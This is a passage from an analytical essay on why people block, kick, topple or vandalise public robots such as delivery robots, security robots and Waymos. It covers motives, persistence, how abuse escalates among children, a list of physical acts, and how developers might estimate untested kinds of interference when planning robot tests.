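How political the attack looks depends heavily on the word used for the attackers. *Address Behaviour Vulnerabilities in the Next Generation of Autonomous Robots* (2021) mentions only "a group of people", which implies no particular motive. Popular Science's *Researchers tortured robots to test the limits of human empathy*, apparently describing the same attack, blames local residents. *Robot Vandalism* calls them "protestors", which assumes the political motive it is arguing for. None of the three includes a statement from anyone who held the tarp.

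Attacks on other K5s show that the type of robot isn't enough to explain why someone attacked it. A drunk man attacked one in a Mountain View parking lot in 2017. Another had patrolled a garage opposite the city hall in Hayward, California, for ten months when a stranger knocked it down and kicked it repeatedly in August 2019, according to an account that Oravec quotes. These two robots and the one in San Francisco were all mobile security cameras, so all three could have symbolized surveillance. There is little other evidence that they did, except in the San Francisco attack.

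People set fire to Waymos in Los Angeles during the June 2025 protests against immigration raids. The setting was political, but individual motives are less clear. Some people in an angry crowd will burn whatever is at hand, and a robotaxi is an easy target because it has no driver to get hurt, fight back or speed away. Evidence that the crowd passed over ordinary parked cars to reach the Waymos would show that the robots meant something to the people who burned them.

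The political explanation fits Los Angeles well, San Francisco fairly well and hitchBOT hardly at all. This is compatible with *Robot Vandalism*, which argues only that some such acts are political. If someone attacks a robot because of who owns it or what it records, developers will not deter them by making it more polite or friendlier-looking. *Defacing the map* describes a related theory, due to Fisher and Baron, in which people vandalize public property because they see it as a symbol of an unfair order, so the robot's behavior would matter little.

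### People who give their reasons

Carolyn Marvin, a retired University of Pennsylvania communications professor, has publicly explained why she stands in front of delivery robots in Philadelphia. She had been doing so for months, according to PhillyVoice's *A retired Penn professor has been blocking Uber Eats robots for months* (2026), when police arrested her on October 14, 2026.

*78-Year-Old Woman Hauled Off In Handcuffs After Blocking Delivery Robot* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that the woman told a local television station she stops delivery robots whenever she sees them because they take the jobs of human delivery workers. On the radio, she criticized rich corporations for casting those workers aside to make more money. When officers ordered her out of the robot's path, she refused, citing her right to free speech. They charged her with one count of disorderly conduct, which she reportedly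 plans to fight.

This is better evidence of motive than a child's answer to a researcher. Marvin has given her reason more than once, it matches what she does, and she has kept to it despite some trouble to herself. Her aim is also limited. Sottile reports that she delays each robot for a few minutes, and there is no sign that she has ever damaged one. A vandal with a grudge and a professor acting on principle could both oppose delivery robots, but only the vandal would damage one.

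The arrest seems to have given Marvin another grievance. She told Sottile, laughing, that she had thought she had more rights than the robot. Her protest began over jobs but is now also about who may stand on a sidewalk, partly because of what the company and the police did.

A person who wants to make a robot stop isn't motivated by its reactions in the way a curious child is. If the robot apologizes, waits or displays a sad face, it has still stopped, which is what she wanted. If it steers around her, she may fail unless she steps in its way again.

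In Sheffield, someone wrote "off our streets" on Starship's delivery robots. The complaint is about territory, with no mention of jobs, and "our" implies that the writer claimed to speak for others. But people may not mean what they write on robots. Whoever wrote "DESTROY ME PLZ" on one in Philadelphia was probably not making a political argument, and the Sheffield writer is anonymous, so nobody can ask what they meant. A slogan is some evidence of a motive, though its writer sacrifices much less than someone who gets arrested.

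Sometimes people who state a grievance are also enraged. In January 2026 a man in San Francisco punched the windows of a Waymo with three people in it, tried to lift it, and yelled that he wanted to kill the passengers for giving money to a robot. One of them, Doug Fulop, described the attack to The New York Times, whose report appears in Global Community Weekly's *Trapped! Inside a Self-Driving Car During an Anti-Robot Attack* (2026). Like Marvin, the man objected to money going to machines. In Cohen's scheme he would belong under rage as much as under politics. The passengers felt helpless because the car did not drive away, as a taxi driver would have.

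Work is the most common theme in these explanations. Oravec compares today's attackers with the machine wreckers of earlier centuries, many of whom planned and timed their damage for the greatest effect. She also quotes a researcher's account of British workplaces, where workers stood in robots' way, committed minor sabotage and refused to cooperate. These people worked beside the robots, so they had more at stake than passersby and more chances to interfere.

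Yet Ouellette found that telling people that robots displace workers made no difference to their willingness to abuse one. An experiment of that kind, however, measures the average person. If one resident in a hundred thousand feels as Marvin does, an ordinary sample would not include such a person. A city the size of Philadelphia would still have about fifteen, and one has been enough to hold up deliveries for months.

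### Attacks for an audience

The three men in Sacramento who slammed a delivery robot onto the pavement also gave a reason in their video's caption, which was about protecting the world from AI. It's impossible to tell whether they wanted to stop AI, attract viewers or amuse each other, and they could have had all three motives.

In late 2025 the Austin company Social Robotics sued the streamer IShowSpeed for damaging its robot Rizzbot during a livestream, according to Billy Penn. This is the clearest case of someone damaging a robot in front of an online audience. Livestreamers earn attention by making things happen while people watch, and a robot suits this because it is expensive and unfamiliar and doesn't get hurt. This incentive doesn't establish that IShowSpeed meant to break anything.

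Wellens and Bassmaster showed with their hitchBOT video that even a fake attack can serve the purpose. Oravec treats attacks staged for online distribution as a separate type and warns that editing and deepfakes could play a part in them. Oravec also notes that videos of people kicking a Boston Dynamics robot dog inspired various copycats. Knightscope also worries about copycats. Its executive vice president, Stacey Stephens, would not tell Wired how many of its robots people had seriously damaged, saying, "I don't want to challenge people."

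An audience probably affects how people interfere with robots as well as whether they do. Throwing a robot to the ground makes a better video than blocking its path, and the next person to film a robot has to do something viewers haven't seen. Attacks for an audience should therefore be brief, dramatic and increasingly inventive, though nobody seems to have checked this against a collection of videos.

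Donald Hantula, a Temple psychologist who advised Ouellette, told Billy Penn that a certain amount of vandalism goes on whatever the target, and that delivery robots are "the new cool thing on the block". If he is right, some of the people now writing on robots would otherwise be writing on bus stops, and they will move on when robots are no longer new. Familiarity may not end the vandalism, though, since people still write on bus stops.

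### Bad character and a tempting offer

People who abuse robots may just be unpleasant in general. *Verbal Disinhibition towards Robots is Associated with General Antisociality* tested this on Twitter in 2018, using two humanlike robots with their own accounts, Bina48 and Sophia. The researchers selected 40 users, half of whom had tweeted something abusive at one of the robots. They then collected 50 of each user's tweets from around the same time and counted how many were abusive. They counted racist, sexualizing and threatening content, as well as simpler insults such as calling someone stupid.

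On average, 15% of the robot abusers' tweets were abusive, compared with 3% of the others' tweets. A second coder checked a tenth of the tweets and mostly agreed with the first. But the abusers varied so much (the standard deviation was 15 percentage points) that a few very abusive people probably account for much of the gap.

*Verbal Disinhibition towards Robots is Associated with General Antisociality* offers two explanations that its data can't separate. The abusive users might have antisocial personalities, or they might have been going through a difficult period when they encountered the robot. Tweets from a year earlier would have helped show which. Insulting Sophia online from home is also very different from kicking a 150-pound delivery robot on a street corner, where somebody might see you.

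Ouellette's experiments, which compared two motives for kicking a delivery robot, suggest that circumstances matter. In what she calls moral violence, people kick the robot because they think it deserves it, for example for moving slowly, malfunctioning or blocking the way. In instrumental violence, they kick it to gain something else, such as money, status or attention. An offer of $100 had more effect than a malfunction, which Ouellette had expected to provoke people. She told Temple Now (2026), the university's news site, that some people will say kicking a robot is wrong and not the kind of thing they do, and then do it for the $100.

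She also examined whether a stable tendency to dehumanize others distinguishes people who abuse robots, and found inconsistent evidence. This doesn't refute the Twitter result, which concerned a different behavior that people had chosen to engage in. A generous payment could also hide differences in character, because if nearly everyone will kick a robot for $100, researchers can't tell who would have done it for nothing.

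### What a wage can buy

Ouellette's result is encouraging for developers who want to hire testers, although she was not studying testers. Developers need not search for people who dislike robots, because ordinary people will kick one for enough money. However, the $100 was specifically for a kick. Paying people works well for getting an act that the payer has already thought of, whereas the children in Osaka and the group with the tarp chose what to do themselves.

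New testers bring some curiosity to the job. On the first morning a tester doesn't know what the robot will do if someone sits on it, and may be as keen as a child to find out. That curiosity is gone by the hundredth rollout, but a developer can change testers often, which makes curiosity one of the easier motives to reproduce. People can also enjoy mistreating a robot when they are paid to do it, to judge by the staff of DVICE, who laughed as they strangled a toy dinosaur for a product test. Any pleasure that comes from doing something forbidden is presumably lost when the owner has given permission.

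Blocking a robot is no longer a protest if the company has given permission. If Avride hired Marvin to stand in front of its robots, their sensors would register the same obstacle, but she would be helping the company improve machines that she wants off the sidewalk. She would probably refuse. A tester who has no quarrel with the company can easily stand where she does, but is unlikely to share her willingness to be led away in handcuffs.

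Another reason anger is hard to reproduce with hired testers is that it usually depends on the robot interfering with something people want to do for themselves. The visitor who insulted the church robot had been talking to it by choice when it broke off the conversation. A commuter behind a slow delivery robot may miss a train. A tester is there to deal with the robot, and is still paid if it blocks the way for ten minutes. Blair and colleagues make a similar point about experiments, where researchers can predict participants' goals with some confidence because the participants have read an information sheet and agreed in advance to meet the robot. They could not do so with visitors to a church.

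Employers also screen testers. They won't knowingly let a drunk person into the test area, and job interviews should filter out at least some of the people who regularly abuse strangers online. Test sessions are usually private, so testers can't attract a large online audience by abusing a robot, and they have to return anything they steal from it.

Testers are not necessarily gentler than the public, because a wage and the owner's permission remove reasons for restraint as well as reasons for attack. A passerby who feels like kicking a robot has to consider the police, cameras, other pedestrians and the risk of looking foolish. A tester has none of these worries and can kick the robot repeatedly. Testers are restrained mainly by their employer, who wants to keep using the robot.

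Motives also affect when a person stops. A streamer may stop once they have good enough footage, while Marvin may stop after a few minutes or when the police arrive. Testers could follow the public's stopping rules without sharing its motives if someone first measured how long real people keep going.

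## How long people persist and how abuse escalates

Carolyn Marvin has been delaying delivery robots for months, though only for a few minutes each. A child who torments a mall robot for a quarter of an hour and never sees it again persists within a single encounter. A developer who wants testers to keep going as long as the public does has to decide whether to copy repeated encounters or long ones.

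### Four kinds of persistence

The simplest measure of persistence is the length of one encounter. Avride estimated that most people satisfy their curiosity about its robots within a minute or so. A typical length can mislead, because a few long encounters may cause most of the trouble. If nine people each block a robot for one minute and a tenth blocks it for eleven, the typical encounter lasts a minute, but the tenth person causes more than half of the lost time.

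Other people interfere briefly but many times. Counting their attempts requires a rule for when one ends and another begins. Nishiwaki and colleagues counted a child's return as a new obstruction only if the child had been out of the robot's path for more than three seconds. The number of attempts and the total time don't always change together. When the robot acted furious, children blocked it less often, but the total time they spent blocking it did not fall detectably.

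The distinction matters to an engineer if the robot's behavior depends on what has already happened to it. Nishiwaki and colleagues gave their robot an anger score from 0 to 100, which rose by two points for each second the robot was blocked and fell by half a point for each second it was not. The robot showed mild anger from 65 points and strong anger from 95. Someone who blocked it continuously would see the first signs of anger after 32.5 seconds. Someone who blocked it for ten seconds at a time, with ten-second breaks, would see them at the end of the fourth attempt. A tester who blocked it once for four seconds would raise the score to only 8 and see no anger.

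Persistence can also mean continuing after the robot objects. Blocking a robot for thirty seconds after it has asked the person to move is better evidence of determination than blocking it for thirty seconds beforehand, when the person may not have realized they were in the way. Some people stop when a robot objects, like the two who walked away from the cookie-serving Nao when it told them off. IEEE Spectrum describes an informal test in which the makers of the radio show Radiolab asked children to hold a Barbie doll, a live hamster and a Furby, a talking furry toy, upside down. The Furby protested loudly, and the children worried that they were hurting it, though they knew it was a toy. Those children were doing what an adult had asked, so they had no misbehavior of their own to justify. This kind of persistence is hard to observe with a delivery robot that silently stops and waits, because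 people have no objection to ignore.

Finally, a person may return on other days, as Marvin does. If a company's log identifies the robot but not the person, someone who interferes on ten days looks like ten people who each interfered once. People who return can also learn how the robot responds and make use of it. Hired testers should be good at this kind of persistence, since they come back every working day.

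All of these measures can understate how long a person would have continued if nothing had interrupted them. Robovie, the robot in the Osaka shopping complex, turned around and left when people refused to move, so the length of a blockade depended on the robot as well as the child. A parent may also call a child away, and a tester has to stop when the rollout's time limit runs out.

### Escaping toward adults

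Dražen Brščić, Hiroyuki Kidokoro and two colleagues wanted the robot Robovie to predict abuse by children in Osaka and get away in time. *Robot Navigation Strategy for Escaping from Children's Bullying* (Kidokoro, Suehiro and colleagues, 2015) reports 117 cases of aggressive behavior by children who had taken an interest in the robot. The count is of episodes, so a few persistent children could account for many of them. According to IEEE Spectrum, one child called the robot an idiot eight times, and on a couple of occasions a child pounded its head with a bottle.

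The researchers built a statistical model of when such abuse occurs. According to IEEE Spectrum, its inputs are how long the interaction has lasted, how dense the pedestrian traffic is, and whether people shorter and taller than 1.4 meters (about 4 feet 7 inches) are present. Height is a rough proxy for age, though many eleven-year-olds are taller than that. The risk is higher away from adults, and it presumably also grows the longer the children stay, since they have more time to go from watching the robot to hitting it.

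Kidokoro and colleagues combined this model with a simulation of how pedestrians move. The robot takes the current situation from a sensor system, simulates how the children would respond to each of its possible next moves, and chooses the move with the lowest predicted chance of abuse. Suppose three children have stopped the robot in an empty corridor with a crowded shop entrance to its left. In the simulation, the robot stays alone with the children if it keeps trying to go straight ahead, but turning left soon puts adults around it and lowers the predicted chance of abuse, so it turns left.

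The researchers tried this in a real shopping mall, and abuse became less frequent. According to IEEE Spectrum, escaping toward a taller person ensures that an adult is there to intervene. Some adults do step in, like the passerby in Philadelphia who shooed schoolchildren away from a delivery robot, though others may do nothing. A watching adult may also be enough to make children behave.

Nishiwaki and colleagues point out that a robot has to interrupt its task to escape. A patrol robot can patrol somewhere else for a while, but a delivery robot has to reach a particular door. A robot that avoids short people will also avoid children who only want to say hello. The height rule suits places where children are the ones abusing robots. On a Philadelphia sidewalk at midnight, a robot that approached tall people for protection could be approaching the people who kick robots.

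The rule also makes the escape behavior hard to test with a single hired tester. The robot treats tall people as protection, so it is unlikely to flee from an adult, however long the adult stands in its way. A proper test would need a group of short people for the robot to flee and tall people nearby for it to move toward.

### From approach to severe abuse

The Osaka model predicts when abuse is likely, but it doesn't describe how a child goes from looking at a robot to punching it. *Process of Escalating Robot Abuse in Children* (Yamada, Kanda and Tomita, 2023) traces the behavior of nine children who seriously abused a robot, from their first encounter with it until they left. The study uses the Trajectory Equifinality Model, a qualitative method for comparing the different routes by which people reach the same outcome.

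The researchers divided escalation into four stages, in which a child approaches the robot, abuses it mildly, abuses it physically and then abuses it severely. Nishiwaki and colleagues place obstruction among the early stages, so blocking the robot's path may be a warning of worse abuse. Yamada (2022), in a Japanese talk notice titled *An Escalation Model of Robot Bullying*, compares the process to bullying between people, which also worsens gradually.

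The researchers chose all nine children because they had committed serious abuse. Their histories can show how children get that far, but not how many others block the robot for a minute and go home. Nine is also a small sample for concluding that severe abuse always builds up gradually. If one in five severe abusers attacked without any buildup, a sample of nine would include none of them about 13% of the time.

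Yamada and colleagues then coded the behavior of 522 children who came into the observed area over 12 hours, and of 363 children who physically abused the robot over 40 hours. They found evidence for five "social guides", their term for events involving other people that push a child toward the next stage.

Children were more likely to approach the robot when other children were there. They were more likely to abuse it mildly when another child was doing so, and the same was true of physical abuse. Children who were already abusing it physically were more likely to go on to severe abuse if they acted together with another child or if others encouraged them.

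These correlations have other possible explanations. Children who go to a mall together are often friends, and friends tend to be alike, so two boys who both kick a robot may each have been inclined to do it alone. The absence of adults could also lead several children to misbehave at once without copying each other. Joint action may also follow escalation, because a child who is already getting rougher may attract a partner. The best evidence would come from an experiment in which randomly chosen children saw another child abuse the robot and the rest did not. Nishiwaki and colleagues had a student show each child how to block a robot, but every child saw the demonstration, so we can't tell what they would have done without it.

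Developers can use the fact that kicking is more common in groups to predict when a robot will get kicked, even if the correlation isn't causal. But separating the children will prevent kicking only if being in a group is part of the cause.

The 363 children who physically abused the robot averaged about nine an hour, while the 522 visitors averaged about 44 an hour. If the two sets of recordings were equally busy, roughly one visiting child in five physically abused the robot. This estimate is shaky, since the researchers may have selected the 40 hours partly because they contained abuse. Even so, it is far above the rates that delivery companies report, such as Serve's figure of less than 1% of trips. The robots, places and definitions all differ, so a developer who used either number for the other setting could be badly wrong.

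It is unclear how well the four stages describe adults. The people who covered a San Francisco security robot with a tarp had either brought the tarp or gone to find one, which suggests a plan more than a gradual loss of restraint. Li Gordon-Washington kicked a delivery robot because it had just run into her. Many videos of attacks would help little, because people tend to start filming when something dramatic is already happening, after any milder stages are over.

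The adults were often with other people too, as in the Philadelphia kicking and the Sacramento video, though Marvin and the man in Hayward seem to have acted alone.

### How small differences multiply

Yamada and colleagues' stages suggest how a group could make severe abuse much more likely without changing any one child very much. Suppose a lone child who comes near a robot has a 0.3 probability of approaching it. A child who approaches has a 0.3 probability of abusing it mildly, a child who does that has a 0.2 probability of going on to physical abuse, and a child who gets that far has a 0.2 probability of going on to severe abuse. These numbers are invented. If nobody skips a stage, the probability of severe abuse is

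0.3 × 0.3 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.0036, or 0.36%.

Now suppose that in a group the same four probabilities are 0.6, 0.6, 0.5 and 0.5. The result is

0.6 × 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.09, or 9%.

Out of 1,000 lone children, 300 would approach the robot, 90 would abuse it mildly, 18 would go on to physical abuse and about four to severe abuse. Out of 1,000 children in groups, the numbers would be 600, 360, 180 and 90. Children in groups are at most two and a half times as likely to take any single step, but 25 times as likely to reach severe abuse, because the increases multiply.

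A short test could easily miss severe abuse. In thirty independent encounters with lone children, the chance of seeing any would be only about 10%, compared with about 94% in thirty encounters with children from different groups. A developer who watched only lone children would probably conclude that severe abuse doesn't happen.

The 9% applies to each child, so the risk is higher when a robot meets a group. If four children acted independently, the chance that at least one would severely abuse the robot would be about 31%. But the children in this example influence each other, and copying would tend to concentrate the abuse in fewer groups, with several children attacking together in each.

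The example also shows why stopping the first child could help. If nobody in the group sets an example of mild or physical abuse, the probabilities of those two steps fall back to the lone child's 0.3 and 0.2. The probability of severe abuse then drops from 9% to 1.8%, even if the group still makes the first and last steps more likely. According to Nishiwaki and colleagues, Yamada's earlier work similarly suggested preventing the first abusive act by a single child, because abuse is very difficult to stop once many children are involved.

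### One tester or several

If people persist partly because they are in a group, one determined tester may not reproduce that persistence, since a lone tester has nobody to copy and nobody who joins in or encourages them. The developer could hire several testers to work together, but whether that would help depends on why children behave worse in groups. Testers might encourage each other if that is what children do, but if the reason is only that friends resemble each other, hired strangers might behave the same together as they would alone.

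A group can also persist for longer than any of its members. Five children who each block a robot for 40 seconds, one after another, hold it up for more than three minutes. They can also stand in front of it and behind it, so it can't escape by backing away. With a robot arm, one person can cover the camera while another holds the wrist, and they can swap when somebody gets tired. A tester working alone will find some of these combinations difficult to reproduce.

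However, a developer can tell a tester to continue for any length of time. The tester could be told to block the robot for ten minutes, start again whenever it gets free, ignore everything it says and come back the next day. That covers all four kinds of persistence, and the developer can also pay three people to do it together. Testers can start with severe abuse, which for a worst-case test is a large advantage over waiting for the public. In the invented example, a lone child reaches that stage in 0.36% of encounters, whereas a tester can reach it in every rollout.

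The instructions are harder to write for a representative test, because the developer would need to know how often people leave after ten seconds and how often they stay for ten minutes. Avride's "within a minute or so" is too vague to supply that. Long encounters also take more of a tester's time to copy. Staging 30 disturbances of four seconds each takes two minutes, while staging 30 ten-minute blockades takes five hours.

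A fixed duration also removes the robot's influence on how long a person continues. In a mall, a child who hears a polite request may lose interest or may call a friend over to hear it again. A tester told to block the robot for ten minutes will do so whether the robot pleads, sounds angry or says nothing. Developers can then learn whether the robot withstands ten minutes of obstruction, but not whether its behavior would have shortened or prolonged the obstruction. To learn that, they have to let testers decide when to stop, and testers may not stop when the public would.

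A time limit also doesn't specify what the tester should do during that time. Someone who stands still for ten minutes persists as long as someone who spends ten minutes looking for the power button, but each exposes the robot to only one kind of interference.

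## What people think of doing to robots

People in Philadelphia blocked, kicked, toppled, ran over, sat on and scrawled on the delivery robots within months of their arrival, and "gyrated upon" at least one, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer.

Sorting such a list by physical effect makes it more useful to an engineer. A hand over a camera and a splash of paint on it both block the robot's view, and one defense may deal with both.

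### What each kind of act defeats

People can block a robot without touching it. A wheeled robot can often steer around one person standing in its path, but a ring of people leaves it no way out. Elektor's *Robot Gets New Routines to Escape Bullying Children* (2015) reports that children in the Osaka mall encircled Robovie to stop it from leaving. The Business Times reports that a crowd in Los Angeles encircled a delivery robot and pounded it at some point in the year to October 2026. The usual fallback is to wait until people lose interest, but a stationary robot is also easy to hit.

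The Osaka children also covered Robovie's visual sensors. A robot can't detect obstacles with covered sensors, and if it navigates by sight, it may also lose track of where it is. Sensors elsewhere on its body may still let it stop safely, but they will seldom let it finish its task. In 2017, protesters in San Francisco threw a tarp over a security robot, which probably blocked all its cameras at once.

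A push that leaves a robot upright shifts it from the position its software has estimated, but the error is usually small and the robot can correct it. Tipping a robot over stops it from driving because its wheels no longer grip the ground, and the delivery robot that Jag Gonzalez rescued in Los Angeles in 2026 had no way to get up. A kick can also damage a robot without toppling it. In September 2015, a drunk man kicked and damaged a Pepper, a humanoid robot that greets customers, in a SoftBank store in Japan (Roberts, 2015).

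Unlike delivery robots, Robovie had arms, and children bent its joints. Forcing a joint can strip its gears or misalign the sensor that measures its angle. If the sensor is misaligned, the software may keep sending the arm to the wrong place long afterward.

Sitting on a robot overloads its motors. If it can still move, the extra weight makes it slower to brake and easier to tip, so the rider may also get hurt. Late-night revelers sat on, kicked and humped a delivery robot in Philadelphia over St. Patrick's Day weekend in 2026, according to Wilkins.

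Picking a robot up disrupts its estimate of its position more than a push does. Robots estimate their position partly from how far their wheels have turned, and the wheels don't turn while somebody is carrying the robot. Roboticists call this the kidnapped robot problem. Satellite positioning helps outdoors, but it can't free a robot that is stuck. It would have done little for the robot that two men tossed into a bush in Leeds, England, in December 2025, in footage that Wilkins describes. Water is worse, because it can destroy the electronics and cut the radio link, so the operator may not know where to look. The Coco robot recovered from a Chicago canal in July 2025 may be an example.

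The effect of paint or dirt depends on where it lands. On a lens, it blocks the camera as a hand would, but it stays after the person leaves. On the lid, it doesn't affect the sensors or motors. The slogan that someone sprayed on two Starship robots in Sheffield in spring 2026 may not have stopped either of them from driving. Earlier that year, a man in Los Angeles photographed a delivery robot smeared with feces. Such a robot might well reach the right door, but nobody would want the food inside, and a test that scores only arrival would still record a success.

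A navigation test can also miss cargo theft, because a robot without a sensor in its compartment will finish its route even if it is empty. In the best-documented thefts, people took cookies from Nao without permission during the 2024 field study, but Nao had no lock to defeat. Wilkins mentions a video of a delivery robot cracked open on a Los Angeles sidewalk, but whoever did it may have been stealing the cargo or just wrecking the robot.

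People also combine these acts. The San Francisco group covered their robot, pushed it over and smeared it with sauce. A robot that can cope with a covered camera or a fall may not cope with both at once, because a remote operator looking at a black image can't tell that the robot is on its side.

### Acts that the test plan left out

In testing, creativity means producing kinds of act that the test plan did not list, so it depends on the plan as much as on the person. Suppose a developer's plan listed the eight kinds of act above: obstructing, covering, toppling, bending, sitting, carrying off, smearing and stealing. The people who kept pressing Nao's power button would count as creative, and so would whoever ran over a robot in Philadelphia. If the developer then added button-pressing to the plan, the next person to press a button would no longer count as creative.

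Creativity in this sense has little to do with technical skill. The children who bent Robovie's joints needed no knowledge of robotics. Skill helps a tester find the most damaging version of an act the developer has already thought of. For example, sliding a cup away at the worst moment takes skilled timing, but it is not a new act if the plan already lists moved objects.

Force is also a separate matter, because a harder kick is still the same kind of act, and a developer can cover the difference by testing a range of forces. The Business Times describes a pedestrian's attack on the robot that Gonzalez had rescued. An engineer would log the man's last kick like any other, even though he first crouched, looked into the robot's LED eyes and told it "You suck".

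Ordinary people can be good at guessing what other ordinary people will do. Jay Slater, a 44-year-old Philadelphian, told The Philadelphia Inquirer that you would have to assume two of the city's robots a year would end up in the river. One conversation with Slater would have cost a developer much less than a robot, and could have led them to add water to a test plan that didn't mention it.

Some new acts come from people who aren't trying to do anything to the robot. For example, a hotel robot might have a camera on a short pole. One guest puts a hand over the lens to see what will happen. Another can't find a hook and hangs a coat on the pole, which also covers the lens. Only the first guest is interfering, because the second didn't mean to get in the robot's way. But both acts are new unless the plan already lists covered cameras, whatever the guests intended.

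A coat hung over the camera may be harder for the robot to deal with than a guest's hand. The guest using a hand is watching for a reaction and will probably let go after getting one. That guest might also respond to a spoken request to uncover the camera, but the coat's owner has gone to dinner and won't hear it. Hired testers are also more likely to think of the hand, because they are looking for ways to obstruct the robot, while the coat's owner only wanted somewhere to hang it. A test plan that specifies how completely the camera is covered, and for how long, would include the coat even if nobody had thought of it.

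In March 2026, a woman in Macau also blocked a robot's path, but without knowing it was there. According to IBTimes UK's *Macau Police Detain Humanoid Robot After 'Harassing' 70-Year-Old Woman*, she had stopped on the pavement at night to use her phone. A Unitree G1, a small humanoid robot, could not get around her and waited behind her with its lights on. She confronted it when she noticed it, police officers escorted the robot away, and she went to hospital. Carolyn Marvin blocks delivery robots in Philadelphia in the same way, but as a protest. Waiting is a good response to a protester who knows the robot is there, but a robot that waits silently behind someone unaware of it can frighten them badly.

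### Ten hours with two trash barrels

The fullest record of unplanned behavior toward robots comes from Astor Place, a busy plaza in New York. *Making Sense of Robots in Public Spaces* (Bu, Fischer and Ju, 2025) analyzes ten hours in the fall of 2022 when two trash barrels, one for recycling and one for landfill, rolled around the plaza on motorized bases made from old hoverboards. Each barrel had a camera above its rim. Two research assistants sat nearby and secretly steered the barrels with joysticks. No sign explained what the barrels were for, and the team asked people for consent only after they had interacted with the barrels.

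The researchers logged 274 interactions, or about one every two minutes. Many people tried to coax the robotic barrels over by waving, whistling or holding out trash. Some asked the robots questions, though the robots couldn't speak, and interpreted a wobble on uneven ground as a yes. Others hugged a barrel, and a French couple who thought it was a prank played along. Some people blocked a camera to see how the robot would respond.

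One man followed the landfill barrel and pointed it out to passersby, asking who was doing this. After a pedestrian said "I love them", he pulled the barrel over by its side, walked off and turned to look back. Bu and colleagues assume that he associated the robots with surveillance, a worry that 14 people raised in interviews. But the motor drowned out most of what he said, and he seems to have been asking who owned the barrel.

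The research assistants had instructions based on video of an earlier trash barrel robot, which had served a campus cafe about ten years before, but they still had to improvise. This is a warning for anyone writing a test plan, because the video showed real people meeting a very similar robot, though in a different place and with a different number of robots. When one barrel got stuck, the other bumped it free, and a girl who saw this asked whether they were fighting, a question that a single barrel could not have prompted.

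The barrels could respond to many of these surprises because people were driving them. An assistant who sees someone whistle can guess what they want and roll the barrel over. A self-driving robot can do that only if its training or programming covers whistling, so the same ten hours might have gone much worse without the assistants. The sessions began at about two in the afternoon on working days, weather permitting, so they leave out nights and weekends.

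### Estimating what nobody has seen yet

No list of recorded acts can be complete, but a developer can estimate how incomplete it is. Alan Turing devised a method while breaking German codes in the Second World War, and his colleague I. J. Good published it in 1953. Let n be the number of acts in a log and f1 the number of kinds that appear in it exactly once. The Good–Turing estimate is then

chance that the next act is of a new kind ≈ f1 / n.

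If a log has 200 acts and 12 kinds appear only once, the chance that the next act will be of a new kind is about 12/200, or 6%. An act in the log would have looked new to somebody who had seen the other 199 only if its kind appears nowhere else, which is true of 12 of the 200. Any of the 200 could have come last, so 12 in 200 is a reasonable guess for the next act.

A developer with this log should expect about three of the next 50 acts (6%) to be of kinds not yet recorded. This estimate is rough. If five other kinds had each appeared exactly twice, the usual approximation would give a 95% confidence interval from about 1.5% to 10.5%. Ecologists estimate the smallest likely number of unseen species with a related formula, f1² / (2 × f2), where f1 and f2 are the numbers of kinds seen exactly once and exactly twice. Here it gives 144/10, or about 14 missing kinds. Each would then account for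 less than half a percent of acts on average, so a short test is unlikely to turn up any particular one.

The 6% says nothing about harm. The next new act could be a hug or a trip into a canal.

The estimate also depends on how finely the developer divides acts into kinds. If someone recodes the same 200 acts so that a kick to the front and a kick to the side are different kinds, and 40 kinds now appear only once, the estimate rises to 20% even though the acts haven't changed. A company could also label every act "contact" and get an estimate of zero. The developer should therefore settle the categories before counting, and it is sensible to sort acts by the function each one defeats.

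The estimate assumes that each act is an independent draw from a stable population. The acts are not independent if people copy each other. Elektor reports that 17% of the interviewed Osaka children said they had followed the lead of others, which would be four of the 23. (Elektor gives the total as 28, but its percentages fit 23.) Suppose the 200 acts came from 50 groups of four, and everyone in a group copied its first member. If 12 groups each did something that no other group did, those 12 kinds of act would appear four times each. No kind would appear exactly once, so the estimate would be zero. Counting each group as a single draw gives 12/50, or 24%. A developer can make this correction only if the log records who was together.

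Viral videos break the other assumption, that the mix of things people try on robots stays the same. If one in every 100,000 of the Sacramento video's nearly 2.5 million views led somebody to copy it, there would be about 25 attempts, perhaps on robots whose logs contained nothing like it. The mix can also change as curiosity about a new robot fades, or when a company expands to another city and meets people who have never seen one. A developer can notice such changes by comparing estimates from recent months with older ones, but only after the changes have begun.

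News reports are a poor substitute for a log because reporters cover new kinds of abuse, such as smearing a robot with feces, and ignore repeated ones, such as kicking. Acts that appear only once are therefore far too common in the news, and an estimate based on these reports would be too high. Delivery companies publish totals without separating them by kind of act, so nobody can calculate f1 from them. The Astor Place recordings may be the best place to start, since Bu and colleagues make the data available on request. Someone could sort the 274 interactions into kinds and count the kinds that occur once.

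An estimate made from a log of testers' acts applies only to the testers. If a tester repeats five familiar disturbances 40 times each, the log contains 200 acts and no kind of act that appears only once, so the estimated chance that the next act will be a new kind is zero. That is probably right for this tester, who has run out of ideas or never had permission to try any, but it doesn't show the developer whether the public has run out of ideas.

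### Robots with arms

Most of the recorded acts have a counterpart for robots with arms, though the counterparts disrupt different functions. Grabbing the gripper resembles bending a joint. Crowding the workspace, the area the arm moves through, is a form of blocking. A robot designed to be safe around people will slow down or stop, so a few people leaning over the table can halt it without touching it. Taking an object away mid-task is like stealing cargo, except that the robot's next movement depends on the object.

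Swapping one object for another has no real equivalent in the abuse of sidewalk delivery robots, because a delivery robot doesn't need to recognize what it is carrying. A robot arm may have to tell one bottle from another, and after a swap it could make every movement perfectly with the wrong bottle.

The public cases from 2025 and 2026 mostly involve humanoids, with plenty of pushing and crowding but hardly any interference with what a robot is handling. The most violent is the attack on Rizzbot, a humanoid in a cowboy hat, on September 16, 2025. According to The Asia Business Daily's *Influencer Sued for $1 Million After Assaulting Robot Influencer*, Rizzbot was a guest on the streamer IShowSpeed's livestream, where the two mocked each other's looks. The robot made an obscene gesture and refused to apologize, and the streamer punched it in the face and choked it.

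FOX 7 Austin's *Rizzbot vs IShowspeed* quotes Joel Levine, the lawyer for the robot's owner, who says that IShowSpeed put the robot in a headlock and pinned it down as it tried to stand back up. According to NDTV's *YouTuber IShowSpeed Sued For Allegedly Causing "Significant Damages" To Viral Humanoid Rizzbot*, the owner claims in a legal petition that the head cameras and the sensor ports behind the neck were damaged and that the robot could no longer walk properly. Levine is arguing one side of a lawsuit, but other people can check the order of events in the livestream, which has had more than 780,000 views.

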